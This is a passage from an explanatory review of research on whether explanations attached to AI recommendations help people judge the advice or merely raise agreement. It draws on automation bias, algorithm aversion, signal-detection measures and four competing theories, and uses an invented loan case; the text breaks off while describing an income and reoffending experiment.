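# Explained and Unexplained AI Advice: Whether Explanations Make People Think or Make Them Agree

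## The two kinds of AI advice and how reliance on them is measured

In AI decision support, an AI system proposes an answer, called a recommendation, and a person makes the final decision. Doctors use such systems to diagnose patients, courts to estimate who will be arrested again, and banks to make lending decisions. Some systems give only the recommendation, which is called an opaque output (much of the literature uses "black box"). Others add an explanation, which here means anything presented with an output as a reason why the system gave it or why it may be right. This definition deliberately includes text that has no connection with how the system computed its answer.

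Explained advice is older than modern machine learning. Nunes and Jannach (2017), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, reviewed 217 studies and traced the practice to early expert systems, which reached conclusions by applying a chain of rules. Designers had these programs print the chain of rules, largely so that users would trust the program, though non-experts often could not follow the rules. Nunes and Jannach also point out that an explanation can help people decide better or persuade them to make a particular choice. Much of the later research is about which of these happens.

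### One rejected loan in four forms

In an invented case, a loan officer has an application for $18,000 from a man who earns $4,000 a month, pays $1,800 a month on existing debts, made two late payments last year and has held the same job for nine years. The bank's system returns one word, "reject". The officer may also know how often the system has been right before. If she was leaning towards approval, she can accept the verdict or overrule it, but nothing in the output helps her choose.

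A feature-based explanation marks which parts of the input counted for or against the recommendation. Here the debt payments counted heavily towards rejection, the late payments counted somewhat towards it, and the nine years in one job counted towards approval. The officer can see which facts to check, and if she knows that one of the late payments was the bank's mistake, she can discount it. The explanation does not show how close the case was, or whether one fewer late payment would have changed the recommendation.

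A counterfactual explanation does give her that kind of information. It shows what change to the input would have changed the system's answer. In this case, the recommendation would have been "approve" if debt payments had been below $1,400 a month. Software finds such explanations by searching for small changes to the input that change the output. Suppose the file also contains a car loan of $450 a month that ends in three weeks. The loan is one detail among many when she has only the feature marks, but with the counterfactual it could be decisive, because the payments will soon fall to $1,350. The counterfactual doesn't help her judge whether $1,400 is a sensible threshold.

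A narrative explanation is a justification in ordinary prose, now usually written by a language model. For example, the officer might read that the applicant's debts already take up a large part of his income, and that his recent late payments suggest he would struggle with more debt. This is the easiest form to read, and the officer could repeat it to the applicant almost word for word. But it leaves out his nine years of steady work, and the same model could have written an equally fluent paragraph in favour of approval. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) argues that fluent advice makes people put less effort into an alternative reading of the case, and so accept the advice uncritically more often.

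*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) also lists example-based explanations, which show comparable cases that got a similar result from the system. Another form is the reasoning trace, the text that some language models display before an answer, which may not reflect how the model reached that answer.

### The hope for explanations and the fears about opaque outputs

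The hope is that explanations will make people look beyond their first hypothesis. In *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019) started from known errors in clinical reasoning and looked for an explanation to counter each one. One error is anchoring, in which a doctor fixes on a diagnosis early and stops exploring others. To counter it, they proposed showing how the patient's readings bear on several diagnoses at once, so that the doctor can see what else the same blood pressure might indicate. They also borrowed the premortem, an exercise in which people assume that their decision has turned out wrong and work out why. Counterfactual explanations could help by showing small changes in the readings that would have led the system to a different diagnosis. For confirmation bias, the habit of collecting support for a view one already holds, they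 advised showing the findings before the system's diagnosis.

They then built a dashboard for intensive care and watched 14 clinicians use it, thinking aloud as they worked through one or two patients in sessions of about half an hour. Some of what they saw fits the hope. One clinician liked the counterfactuals "because it's a matter of possibility" and found them helpful for ranking the candidate diagnoses. Most, however, avoided the system's prediction until they had formed their own diagnosis, then consulted it for alternatives. The one clinician who started from the predictions did so on a second patient, after seeing the system get the first one right, and made a mistake. These were design sessions without a comparison group, and the researchers sometimes prompted people to look at a particular explanation, so the sessions show that explanations can be used this way but give little evidence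 of how often they are. The hope also rests on specific designs that set several answers side by side or put the findings first, whereas the usual explained recommendation gives one verdict followed by the reasons for it. Haag also cites a contrary result from Bauer and colleagues in 2023, in which explanations changed how people weighed the information in front of them, and their performance fell.

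About opaque outputs there are two fears, and they point in opposite directions.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of searching and thinking for oneself. The term comes from aviation research, where Mosier and colleagues defined it as using such cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring). It leads to omission errors, when people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, when they follow a wrong instruction. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work with Mosier, describes an experiment in which 80 students ran a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid. On six of 100 events the aid directed the wrong action. The students knew that their gauges were always accurate and that the aid was not, yet they followed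 an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and only one person followed none. On six other events the aid gave no prompt, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without one.

The students underrated the aid, estimating that about 82% of its directives were correct when 94% were, so blind faith does not explain why they followed it. According to the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. *Check the box!*, a paper on using AI to choose job candidates, cites somewhat more hopeful studies, in which people who saw the system make errors during training later checked its output more. Perhaps seeing errors weakens the bias without removing it.

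Algorithm aversion is the opposite response, a preference for a human forecaster over a better algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*, which reports five studies. In the first, 361 people forecast how well business-school applicants had later done, and chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. Some had first seen the model's forecasts for 15 applicants next to the true results. Across the studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after the same mistake.

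Later work has narrowed the claim. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), an analysis of 163 studies, found that people modestly preferred AI when they saw it as more capable than humans and felt no need for personal treatment (Cohen's d of 0.27, the difference between averages in standard deviations). Otherwise, they preferred humans by a larger margin (d of −0.50). MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of patients who want a human doctor to check for skin cancer even if an AI system is more accurate, because they feel that their own circumstances need understanding. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) estimated consumers' average aversion to AI at only −0.21 and found that it depended heavily on context.

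Neither of the founding experiments was a test of explanations. Skitka's aid and Dietvorst's model gave everyone bare answers, so these studies show people following or abandoning opaque advice and leave open whether reasons would have changed anything. In the case of aversion the trigger was a visible mistake, and a system that explains itself makes those too. (Whether professionals dismiss advice because it is opaque is a separate matter, with its own evidence.)

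### Overreliance, underreliance, discrimination and criterion

Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses the terms this way. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that people follow, and the underreliance rate is the share of right recommendations that they reject. Anything that makes people more willing to accept advice in general lowers underreliance and raises overreliance, without making them better at judging the advice.

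Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology concerned with telling a signal from noise, separates the two things. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI recommendations. Let H be the share of right AI answers that people accept, and F the share of wrong AI answers that they accept. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, with z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.2) = −0.84. In the model behind the formulas, each recommendation gives a person an impression of how sound it is. These impressions follow one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong ones. Right answers leave better impressions on average, but the curves overlap, and the person accepts any recommendation whose impression is above a threshold. Discrimination, d', is the distance between the peaks of the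 curves, and at zero the person cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the peaks. The person leans towards accepting recommendations when c is negative and towards rejecting them when it is positive.

Suppose three groups of loan officers get advice from the same system, which is right on 80 of every 100 applications. The first group sees recommendations without explanations. The second also sees a persuasive but uninformative explanation, and the third sees an informative one that helps officers spot some of the system's mistakes. The acceptance rates are invented, and an officer who rejects a wrong recommendation counts as deciding correctly.

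| Output | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d' | c | Recommendations accepted, of 100 | Correct decisions, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 | 74 | 74 |
| Persuasive explanation | 90% | 65% | 0.90 | −0.83 | 85 | 79 |
| Informative explanation | 85% | 25% | 1.71 | −0.18 | 73 | 83 |

For the first row, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.50) is 0, so d' is 0.84 and c is −0.42.

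The persuasive explanation raises agreement from 74 to 85 but hardly changes d', so nearly all of its effect is to make officers more willing to accept the advice. If these officers had discriminated exactly as well as the first group and only lowered their criterion to −0.83, they would have accepted about 90% of the right answers and 66% of the wrong ones, which is nearly what they did.

Their accuracy still improves, from 74 to 79, because this system is usually right, so accepting its recommendations more readily helps. An officer who accepted all 100 recommendations unread would score 80. With these acceptance rates, the persuasive explanation helps only if the system is right more than 60% of the time; at 50% it lowers accuracy from 65 to 62.5. The informative explanation halves overreliance and doubles d', yet agreement is 73, one less than with no explanation. A researcher who recorded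 only agreement would conclude that the explanation had no effect.

The best value for c depends on how accurate the person and the AI are and on the consequences of each kind of mistake. Berger and colleagues show that a neutral criterion (c = 0) is best when the two are about equally accurate, and that a lower one is better when the AI is more accurate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats overreliance as a criterion "too lenient for the stakes" and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. Wrongly accepting "reject" loses the bank a customer, while wrongly accepting "approve" may lose it $18,000, so the officer has good reason to want more evidence before she accepts "approve."

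Small samples make d' hard to estimate. If an officer sees five wrong recommendations and accepts all five, F is 1 and z(F) is infinite. The usual correction adds one half to the number accepted and one to the total, which makes F 5.5/6, or 0.92. The resulting d' is usable but rough, and it deserves little weight when it is based on only a handful of AI errors.

Real data can look quite different from the invented example. Berger and colleagues reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. When people initially disagreed with the AI and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in only 34% of cases. When they disagreed and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 80% of cases and switched in 20%. These pooled shares give a d' of roughly 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, which indicates a clear lean towards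 rejecting the advice. Much of the difference from the loan officers arises because Berger's shares cover only disagreements, whereas an H calculated over all recommendations also includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer without the AI. In sixteen further conditions that included explanations, Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern in either d' or c.

### Whether anyone considered an alternative

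An officer who agrees with "reject" may have spent ten minutes building the case for approval, or may have clicked without reading. Her agreement and accuracy are the same either way. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions. Eight reported the agreement fraction, the share of decisions that match the AI's, and eight reported the switch fraction, the share that people changed after seeing its advice. None of these measures shows whether people relied on the AI in the right cases, let alone what they thought about. Discrimination is a better measure of whether they relied on it in the right cases, but not a much better measure of what they thought about. If the officer has noticed that the system does badly with self-employed applicants, she can overrule it on every one of them and get a respectable d' without weighing a single case.

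Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found an effect of AI advice that could not be seen from accuracy alone. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some people had no AI help, some got a recommendation with or without an explanation, and some got hypothesis-driven support, which here let them explore the evidence without giving a recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d' differed reliably between the groups, but the criterion c did. Compared with no help, c was 0.19 lower with a bare recommendation and 0.34 lower with an explained one, while hypothesis-driven support made no significant difference. H and F have another meaning here, since a hit is a theme correctly found, so the lower c means that people declared a theme present on less evidence, which changed their mix of mistakes.

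Reading time is the simplest of the measures that come closer to the thinking itself. In the same experiment, people took 48.5 seconds per decision with hypothesis-driven support and 28.9 with a bare recommendation. Someone who clicks almost immediately can't have weighed two answers, but a longer time doesn't show that they did, because a display with more to explore takes longer to get through regardless of how much the person thinks.

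Requests for evidence are more informative, because the person has to act. *Check the box!* treats verification behaviour as a sign of weaker automation bias, since a user who opens the applicant's file is at least not treating the recommendation as final. But we still don't know what she is looking for, and she may open the file to find support for "reject", which would be confirmation bias.

To measure changes of mind, researchers need to know what people thought before they saw the advice. In 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, people decided first, then saw the advice, then could revise their answer. With this procedure, researchers can measure how often people who were wrong switch to a correct AI answer and how often people who were right keep their answer when the AI is wrong (Berger's 34% and 80% are figures of this kind). But someone who switches may simply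 be deferring to the AI, and someone who doesn't may have reconsidered carefully. The procedure also affects the reliance it measures, because people who commit to an answer first already have an alternative of their own whenever the AI disagrees, whereas an officer who opens a file with "reject" printed at the top may never form one.

The last measure is willingness to withhold an answer. An officer who writes "not yet, send me the last three pay slips" has seen that the evidence does not settle the answer. Few experiments can record this because, as Raees and Papangelis note, most measures assume that people either accept the advice or reject it. Experiments that allow people to hold back need to score it separately. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* counts holding or refusing work as a false alarm if no written rule has been broken, and says the person should raise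 the matter with whoever owns the decision. An officer who holds back every file has shown no more thought than one who accepts every recommendation, so the score should reflect how much more often people hold back when the recommendation is wrong than when it is right.

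## Theories of when people examine an explanation and when they accept it

A loan officer who sees three reasons printed under "reject" may examine them, or she may simply feel reassured that there are reasons. Researchers have proposed four accounts of what makes the difference. It is mental habit in the dual-process account, the effort of checking in the cost-benefit account, and what the explanation contains in the verifiability account. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) blames the recommendation itself. A bank that blamed habit would slow its officers down, whereas a bank that agreed with Miller would stop showing them recommendations.

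### Dual-process accounts: the explanation as a sign of competence

Dual-process theories divide thinking into System 1, which is fast, automatic and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow, deliberate and tiring. According to the psychologist Jonathan Evans, people answer from intuition by default and analyse only when they notice a conflict or feel unsure.

This suggests why an explanation might discourage thought. People who know what they are doing can usually give reasons, so the officer treats the presence of reasons as a sign that the system is competent. She becomes less uncertain and so has less reason to analyse the reasons themselves. Miller traces this reading to Buçinca and colleagues (2021) and to Gajos and Mamykina (2022), who found that explanations failed to reduce overreliance and sometimes increased it. They concluded that people had not paid attention to the explanations.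 Miller also cites Eiband and colleagues (2019) as evidence that people can become overconfident even when an explanation contains no useful information.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) applies a similar idea to reasoning traces. Because a visible chain of reasoning resembles human thought, people assume the system has the abilities that such thought would require. It then seems natural to let the system judge for them.

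If this is right, the content of an explanation should matter little. Three reasons that merely restate "reject" should raise acceptance about as much as three informative ones, and should do so for right and wrong recommendations alike, so that the criterion c falls and discrimination d' stays the same. The account would be weakened if people rejected wrong recommendations more often whenever the explanation contained a visible mistake, with nothing else prompting them to think. The last condition is needed because supporters already expect people to analyse when a "cognitive forcing" design makes them, for example by having them decide before they see the AI's answer.

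However, this theory is easy to adjust after the fact to fit the result. If the officer catches a mistake, a supporter can say that the mistake created a conflict, which activated System 2. To be testable, the theory has to specify in advance which explanations will create a conflict.

Miller agrees that people often ignore explanations but warns against treating intuition as a problem. Experts commonly use it to come up with likely answers before testing them, and Coderre and colleagues (2003) found that intuition worked better than step-by-step hypothesis testing for diagnosing stomach and bowel disease. Schulze and Hertwig (2021) argue that many well-known biases shrink when people can practise, gather information and get feedback, instead of responding to a single written scenario. Most participants in the explanation experiments were not experts and had little at stake, whereas an experienced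 officer who overrules a "reject" recommendation within seconds may be using good judgement.

### The three-system theory and cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, object that dual-process theories place all thinking inside the head. They add System 3, the reasoning an AI system does, and treat it as a participant in a person's thinking rather than a tool.

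Shaw and Nave distinguish several routes to an answer. In cognitive offloading, people delegate part of the work and keep thinking. For example, a loan officer has a chatbot add up an applicant's debts, then weighs the total herself. In cognitive surrender, she asks the chatbot whether to approve the loan and adopts its answer as her own judgement without checking it. At the extreme, which Shaw and Nave call autopilot, she passes the answer on without thinking about the application at all.

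Shaw and Nave expect people to surrender to an AI's answer when it is fluent and confident, and when they are short of time, know little about the subject or trust AI. A surprising or awkwardly worded answer may instead prompt deliberate thinking (System 2). People who surrender should rarely override the AI, justify their answers briefly and be confident even when wrong, and their accuracy should rise and fall with the AI's. The prediction would fail if people who consulted an AI were equally accurate whether it was right or wrong. Shaw and Nave think surrender can be rational, since deferring to a system with a better record can be the best policy.

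In Shaw and Nave's own experiments, participants' accuracy did follow the AI's, but the researchers counted anyone who followed a wrong answer as having surrendered, which would include a person who checked the answer and made a mistake. The chatbot also gave a short rationale with every answer, so the results cannot show whether rationales encourage surrender. The theory doesn't settle this either, because fluent text should encourage surrender, yet Shaw and Nave suggest that transparent explanations may prompt more careful thought.

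Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, doubt that the theory describes anything new. A patient who accepts a confident doctor's diagnosis without following the reasoning also adopts someone else's judgement, which philosophers already call epistemic deference. The researchers expect that a confident human adviser who gave the chatbot's answers would produce much the same results. An experiment could test this and show whether the theory needs a separate system for AI. But they also cite Glickman and Sharot (2025), who found that people's biases grew more through contact with AI than with other people, which suggests that deference to AI and deference to people may differ.

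They also object that people can only surrender to something outside themselves, so System 3 cannot be a system of the mind. This is largely a dispute about names, because Shaw and Nave say that System 3 lies outside the brain. Another objection is more relevant to explanations. The three-system theory describes people who consult an AI, but much AI now works in the background, for instance by choosing which search results a person sees. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues defend a rival theory, System 0, in which AI shapes information before intuition or deliberation begins. If they are right about how common this is, people will often have no recommendation to question and no occasion to ask for reasons.

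### The cost-benefit account: people check when it pays

People do not accept everything a machine offers, and few would send a suggested automatic reply to an important email from their boss. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, take such cases as evidence that overreliance is a choice and not a fixed feature of human thinking. They argue that people can rely on the AI or engage with the task, by doing it alone or by checking the AI's answer. People choose, not necessarily consciously, whichever option seems to offer the most reward after subtracting the effort.

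Vasconcelos and colleagues state the model in words, but it is easy to express in numbers. Let R be the value of a right decision to the person, p the AI's accuracy, q the accuracy she would reach by checking, and k the effort of checking, in the same units as R. Then

value of accepting = pR

value of checking = qR − k

and checking pays when (q − p)R is greater than k.

Suppose a right decision is worth 10 points to the officer and the AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting its recommendation is then worth 8 points on average. Checking would raise her accuracy to 95% but take effort equivalent to 3 points, which leaves 6.5, so she accepts without checking. If an explanation reduces that effort to 1 point, checking is worth 8.5 and she checks. If the AI is right 90% of the time, accepting is worth 9, so she accepts without checking even with the explanation.

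| Situation | R | p | k | Value of accepting | Value of checking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare recommendation | 10 | 80% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 | Accept |
| Explanation that is easy to check | 10 | 80% | 1 | 8 | 8.5 | Check |
| Same explanation, better AI | 10 | 90% | 1 | 9 | 8.5 | Accept |
| Bare recommendation, higher stakes | 30 | 80% | 3 | 24 | 25.5 | Check |

The better AI leads to worse decisions, because the officer checks the weaker system's advice and is right 95 times in 100, but accepts the stronger system's advice and is right 90 times. She still considers herself better off with the stronger system because she saves the effort of checking. Even a check that never failed would be worth only 9 to her, the same as accepting. The formula also includes only her own reward. An applicant the bank wrongly rejects may lose a great deal, but his loss affects her choice only if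 she cares about it or the bank holds her accountable for it.

The model could also explain why so many explanations have made no difference. If an AI estimates the calories in a photographed meal and lists the calories in each ingredient as its explanation, a person who wants to check the total has to estimate the ingredients, which is about as much work as estimating the meal. Similarly, following a written argument about a reading passage can take as much effort as reading the passage. Explanations should help most on hard tasks, because checking an answer without an explanation means doing the hard task, while a good explanation may be no harder to check than one for an easier task.

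Vasconcelos and colleagues explain cognitive forcing the same way. When a design makes people wait or think before they see the AI's answer, relying on the AI takes effort, so fewer people do it. The researchers note that forcing in Buçinca's experiment reduced acceptance of right answers as well as wrong ones, which would be odd if forcing had simply made people think better.

The account would be wrong if people still accepted just as many wrong answers when checking became much easier or the reward much larger. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested it in maze experiments, and overreliance mostly changed as they had predicted. Shaw and Nave found that payment for right answers, combined with immediate feedback, reduced surrender but did not end it. This result doesn't settle whether the account is right, because the payment may have been too small to justify the effort, or people may sometimes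 accept an answer without weighing the effort against the reward at all.

A harder problem for the cost-benefit account is that nobody can directly observe the effort that people weigh against the benefits. The students in Skitka's study followed most of the aid's wrong directives although they knew that their gauges were more reliable. A defender could reply that checking the gauges must have seemed more effort than it was worth, but this is circular because it infers the effort from the behaviour it is meant to explain. Vasconcelos and colleagues partly answer this objection by putting a price on effort separately, through choices that showed how much pay people would give up to have an explanation.

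Before reading an explanation, people also need some idea of how much effort it will take to check. Participants in the maze experiments learned this in a practice phase with feedback. An officer on her first day with a new system has had no such practice, so the account probably describes experienced users better than new ones.

### The verifiability account: people check when they can

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, judge explanations by whether they help produce complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. They argue that an explanation contributes to this only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer.

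Their main example is a maze. The AI states that a route exists from the entrance to the exit, and without an explanation a person can confirm this only by solving the maze. If the AI draws its route, the person can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall. Checking is also easier than solving in computer science problems such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no linked points match. Finding a colouring can take exponentially long, but checking a proposed one only requires looking at each link once. A route that crosses a wall doesn't disprove the AI's claim, however, because another route may exist.

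Most explanations lack this property because they describe how the model reached its answer. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The review ends by calling the film terrible, which a reader who looks only at the highlights will miss. But if the AI highlights a sentence in a trusted reference work that says Einstein was born in Ulm, that sentence is enough to establish where he was born. Both explanations are highlighted text, so the form of an explanation does not determine whether it helps.

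Highlighting the features an AI relied on can sometimes expose a serious fault, as when an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this rarely improves decisions. An AI can be wrong for reasons that look sensible, so the explanation doesn't reveal the error. It can also be right for a bad reason, and a person who notices may reject the correct answer. Even if she avoids that mistake, she still has to solve the problem from scratch.

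Faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects the model's computation, therefore matters little for a single decision. A justification that the system made up afterwards is useful if it lets the person check the advice, but an accurate list of a large model's weights is not useful, because nobody could work through it.

To support the argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation. In all five cases where they judged that it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other cases, they found no such gain. In the remaining three there was a gain, but people also achieved a gain when they saw only a recommendation and a confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they sorted them. They classed written rationales as verifiable for trivia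 questions but not for logic problems, and another reader might have classed them differently.

A better test of the theory is its prediction about a maze with three exits, where a person must choose the exit with the shortest route. If the AI recommends one exit and draws only its route, the theory predicts no complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together won't do better than either alone, because one route doesn't show how long the others are. If the AI draws the shortest route to each of the three exits, the theory predicts that they will do better together. A clear gain from the single route would count against the theory.

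Explanations of loan decisions are hard to use to verify the advice. Psychologists who study groups distinguish problems with a demonstrable answer, such as puzzles, from matters of judgement. Laughlin and Ellis (1986) found that a group solving demonstrable mathematical problems needed only one member with the right answer, who could then show the others. Fok and Weld class loan applications as matters of judgement. One applicant may repay a loan while another with an identical file defaults. The counterfactual about payments of $1,400 a month shows the officer where the system's threshold lies, but she cannot use it to verify that this applicant would default.

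Some researchers object to the usual definition of overreliance because it judges a person's decision by whether the AI turned out to be right. Suppose an AI recommends approving two applicants, an officer accepts both recommendations, and only one is correct. Under this definition, she is right in one case and wrong in the other, although she had the same information in both. These researchers would instead ask whether she could expect the AI to do better than she would, given what she knew. This is fairer to her as an individual, but it requires good estimates of her accuracy and the AI's. Acceptance rates over many cases remain the simplest way to see whether people tell right answers from wrong ones.

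### Miller's argument against recommendations

Miller asks the reader to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you which decision they think is right, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. Most AI advice resembles Bluster's. When Miller asked an audience of over 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster, but this is weak evidence about which friend leads to better decisions. Miller reports that Buçinca's participants least liked the designs that most reduced overreliance.

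The argument rests on the idea that people make sense of a puzzling event by thinking of possible causes, looking for evidence for and against each one, and settling on the cause that fits best. A doctor does this with diseases when a patient has unexplained symptoms. Once an AI has given a diagnosis, she has the different puzzle of why the system produced it. An explanation helps her with that puzzle but may do little to help her work out what is causing the symptoms.

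A recommendation also encourages fixation, in which a person looks for support for one answer and neglects the others. The usual explanation cannot correct this, because it gives only reasons for the recommended answer and against the alternatives. The officer can learn why the system chose "reject" over "approve", but not what might make approval a good decision. Miller therefore calls such explanations persuasive, even when every statement in them is true.

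The alternative is hypothesis-driven support, which Miller calls evaluative AI. In one example, the system narrows seven possible diagnoses of a skin lesion to three without choosing among them. The doctor selects one, basal cell carcinoma, and the system shows her that the lesion's position, colour, scarring and bleeding count for it, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then do the same with the other two. Miller intends this for fairly high-stakes decisions where people have enough time to explore, and accepts that recommendations may work better when people have to make many decisions.

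Miller cites a study that complicates the argument. Rudolph (2003) watched trainee anaesthetists deal with a problem. Those who fixed on one explanation did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did not do much better. The trainees who did best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This suggests that starting from one answer does little harm if people then test it, so a recommendation presented with the best evidence against it might work as well as no recommendation.

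Miller's claim would be in doubt if people given the same evidence for and against each answer judged equally well with and without a recommendation. Benk and Miller's word experiment found no reliable gain in accuracy or discrimination from hypothesis-driven support, but it is only a partial test of the claim because participants did not all see the same information.

Miller also concedes that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too, and that exploring several answers takes more effort. Miller hopes people will engage more when they control which answers to explore.

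### Where the accounts agree and where they predict different results

All four accounts suggest that the most common design, a recommendation with a list of influential features, should do little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. None gives a reason to think that making the list more faithful to the model would be enough to change this.

The cost-benefit and verifiability accounts are closely related, and Fok and Weld draw on the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues. In the formula, verifiability affects q as well as k. If an explanation gives the officer no way to improve on the AI's accuracy, q is no higher than p, and checking wastes effort however large the reward. The two accounts differ when stakes rise on a task whose answers nobody can verify. An officer with a large bonus at risk may believe that careful reading will make her more accurate, and so spend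 longer on the feature marks, but Fok and Weld would expect no improvement in her decisions.

Most of the expectations below are inferences from the theories, since their authors seldom discuss one another's cases directly.

| Change | Dual-process | Cost-benefit | Verifiability | Miller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty reasons replace informative ones | Little change | Less checking, if the old reasons made it easier | Worse decisions, if the old reasons allowed a check | Little change while the recommendation stays |
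| A larger reward for right decisions | Little change unless it prompts reflection | More checking | Better decisions only where a check is possible | More searching, mostly for support for the recommendation |
| The same evidence without a recommendation | Less passive acceptance | More effort from everyone | Worse decisions where the AI's answer was easy to verify | Better comparison of the answers |

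The theories disagree most about whether the AI should give a recommendation at all. Fok and Weld consider a recommendation with a checkable proof the ideal form of advice. Without the recommendation, someone solving a large maze would lose the benefit of the AI's search. Miller argues that the recommendation stops people from comparing answers. They may both be right about different tasks, since Fok and Weld's best examples are puzzles and factual questions, while Miller's main example is a diagnosis in which the evidence supports several answers.

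The three-exit maze could help to separate them, because drawing all three routes lets people both check the recommended exit and compare it with the others. An experimenter could show everyone the three routes but recommend an exit to only half the participants. If people given a wrong recommendation chose a longer route more often than people given none, even with the shorter one drawn in front of them, that would support Miller's explanation. If they compared the routes and ignored the bad advice, a recommendation would seem to do little harm once people can check it.

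## Experiments that add feature-based explanations to a recommendation

On all four accounts, marking the features that influenced a recommendation should do little good, yet this is one of the designs researchers have tested most. In the standard experiment, researchers randomly assign people to see the same AI recommendations either with or without explanations. They know the right answers and make sure the AI gets some cases wrong, so they can count how often each group accepts a wrong recommendation. Many experiments add a third group without AI help, to show what people would have answered by themselves.

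Early experiments of this kind often seemed to show that explanations help. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people using it. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with AI help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. People could therefore become more accurate simply by agreeing with the AI more often, as with the persuasive explanation in the loan example.

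### Reviews and law-school questions

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI did about equally well. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions like those on the LSAT, the US law-school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, while people in a pilot study were right on 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews. On the logic questions, the AI scored 65% and people scored 67%. Current language models do far better. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 remained in each group after screening.

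All participants who had AI help saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, so the experiment measured what explanations add to a confidence score. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, according to a program called LIME. For the logic questions, no program could produce reasonable explanations, so the researchers wrote short arguments instead. Participants learned after each answer whether they were right. In the review tasks, they earned an extra bonus only if their accuracy exceeded 90%, which they could not achieve by copying the AI.

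People with AI help did better on average than either the AI or people alone, but explanations added no significant gain. On the beer reviews, accuracy was 82% without help, 89% with a recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when the AI also highlighted words that supported its answer.

On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects nearly cancelled out in the averages. A lower criterion would produce this pattern. However, Bansal and colleagues report significance tests only for overall accuracy, so the two separate effects deserve some caution.

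The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people with explanations were about 5% more accurate than people with only the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see these mistakes for themselves and learned to rely on the AI less. In the comments they analysed, 30% of the book-review participants said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% on the logic questions. But they also report that the AI's errors overlapped with people's errors more on the book reviews than on the other tasks, which is hard to reconcile with this suggestion.

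Explanations that used phrases a researcher picked by hand worked no better than those that used words picked by LIME. In another version, the AI also highlighted evidence for the opposite answer whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with it less on those reviews, but their overall accuracy did not improve. The AI was still right on 18 of the 25 reviews in the low-confidence half, so people who became equally wary of all of them would lose more right answers than they gained.

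Of the 138 coded comments in which participants mentioned using the explanations, only 17 described using them to check the AI's reasoning, while 29 described using them to skim the text faster. People's accounts of their own thinking are unreliable, but these comments are consistent with the idea that explanations persuade people without getting much scrutiny.

### Income and reoffending

In the same year, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues reported an experiment in which explanations did not clearly increase agreement with the AI (*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*). They counted two earlier experiments in which explanations had helped and three in which they had made no difference or done harm.

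In one study, 300 people judged either whether someone had a high income, using census records, or whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years, using the defendant's record. Some participants had no AI help, and some saw an AI recommendation. Others saw the recommendation along with the few facts that were enough to produce it, whatever the rest of the record contained.

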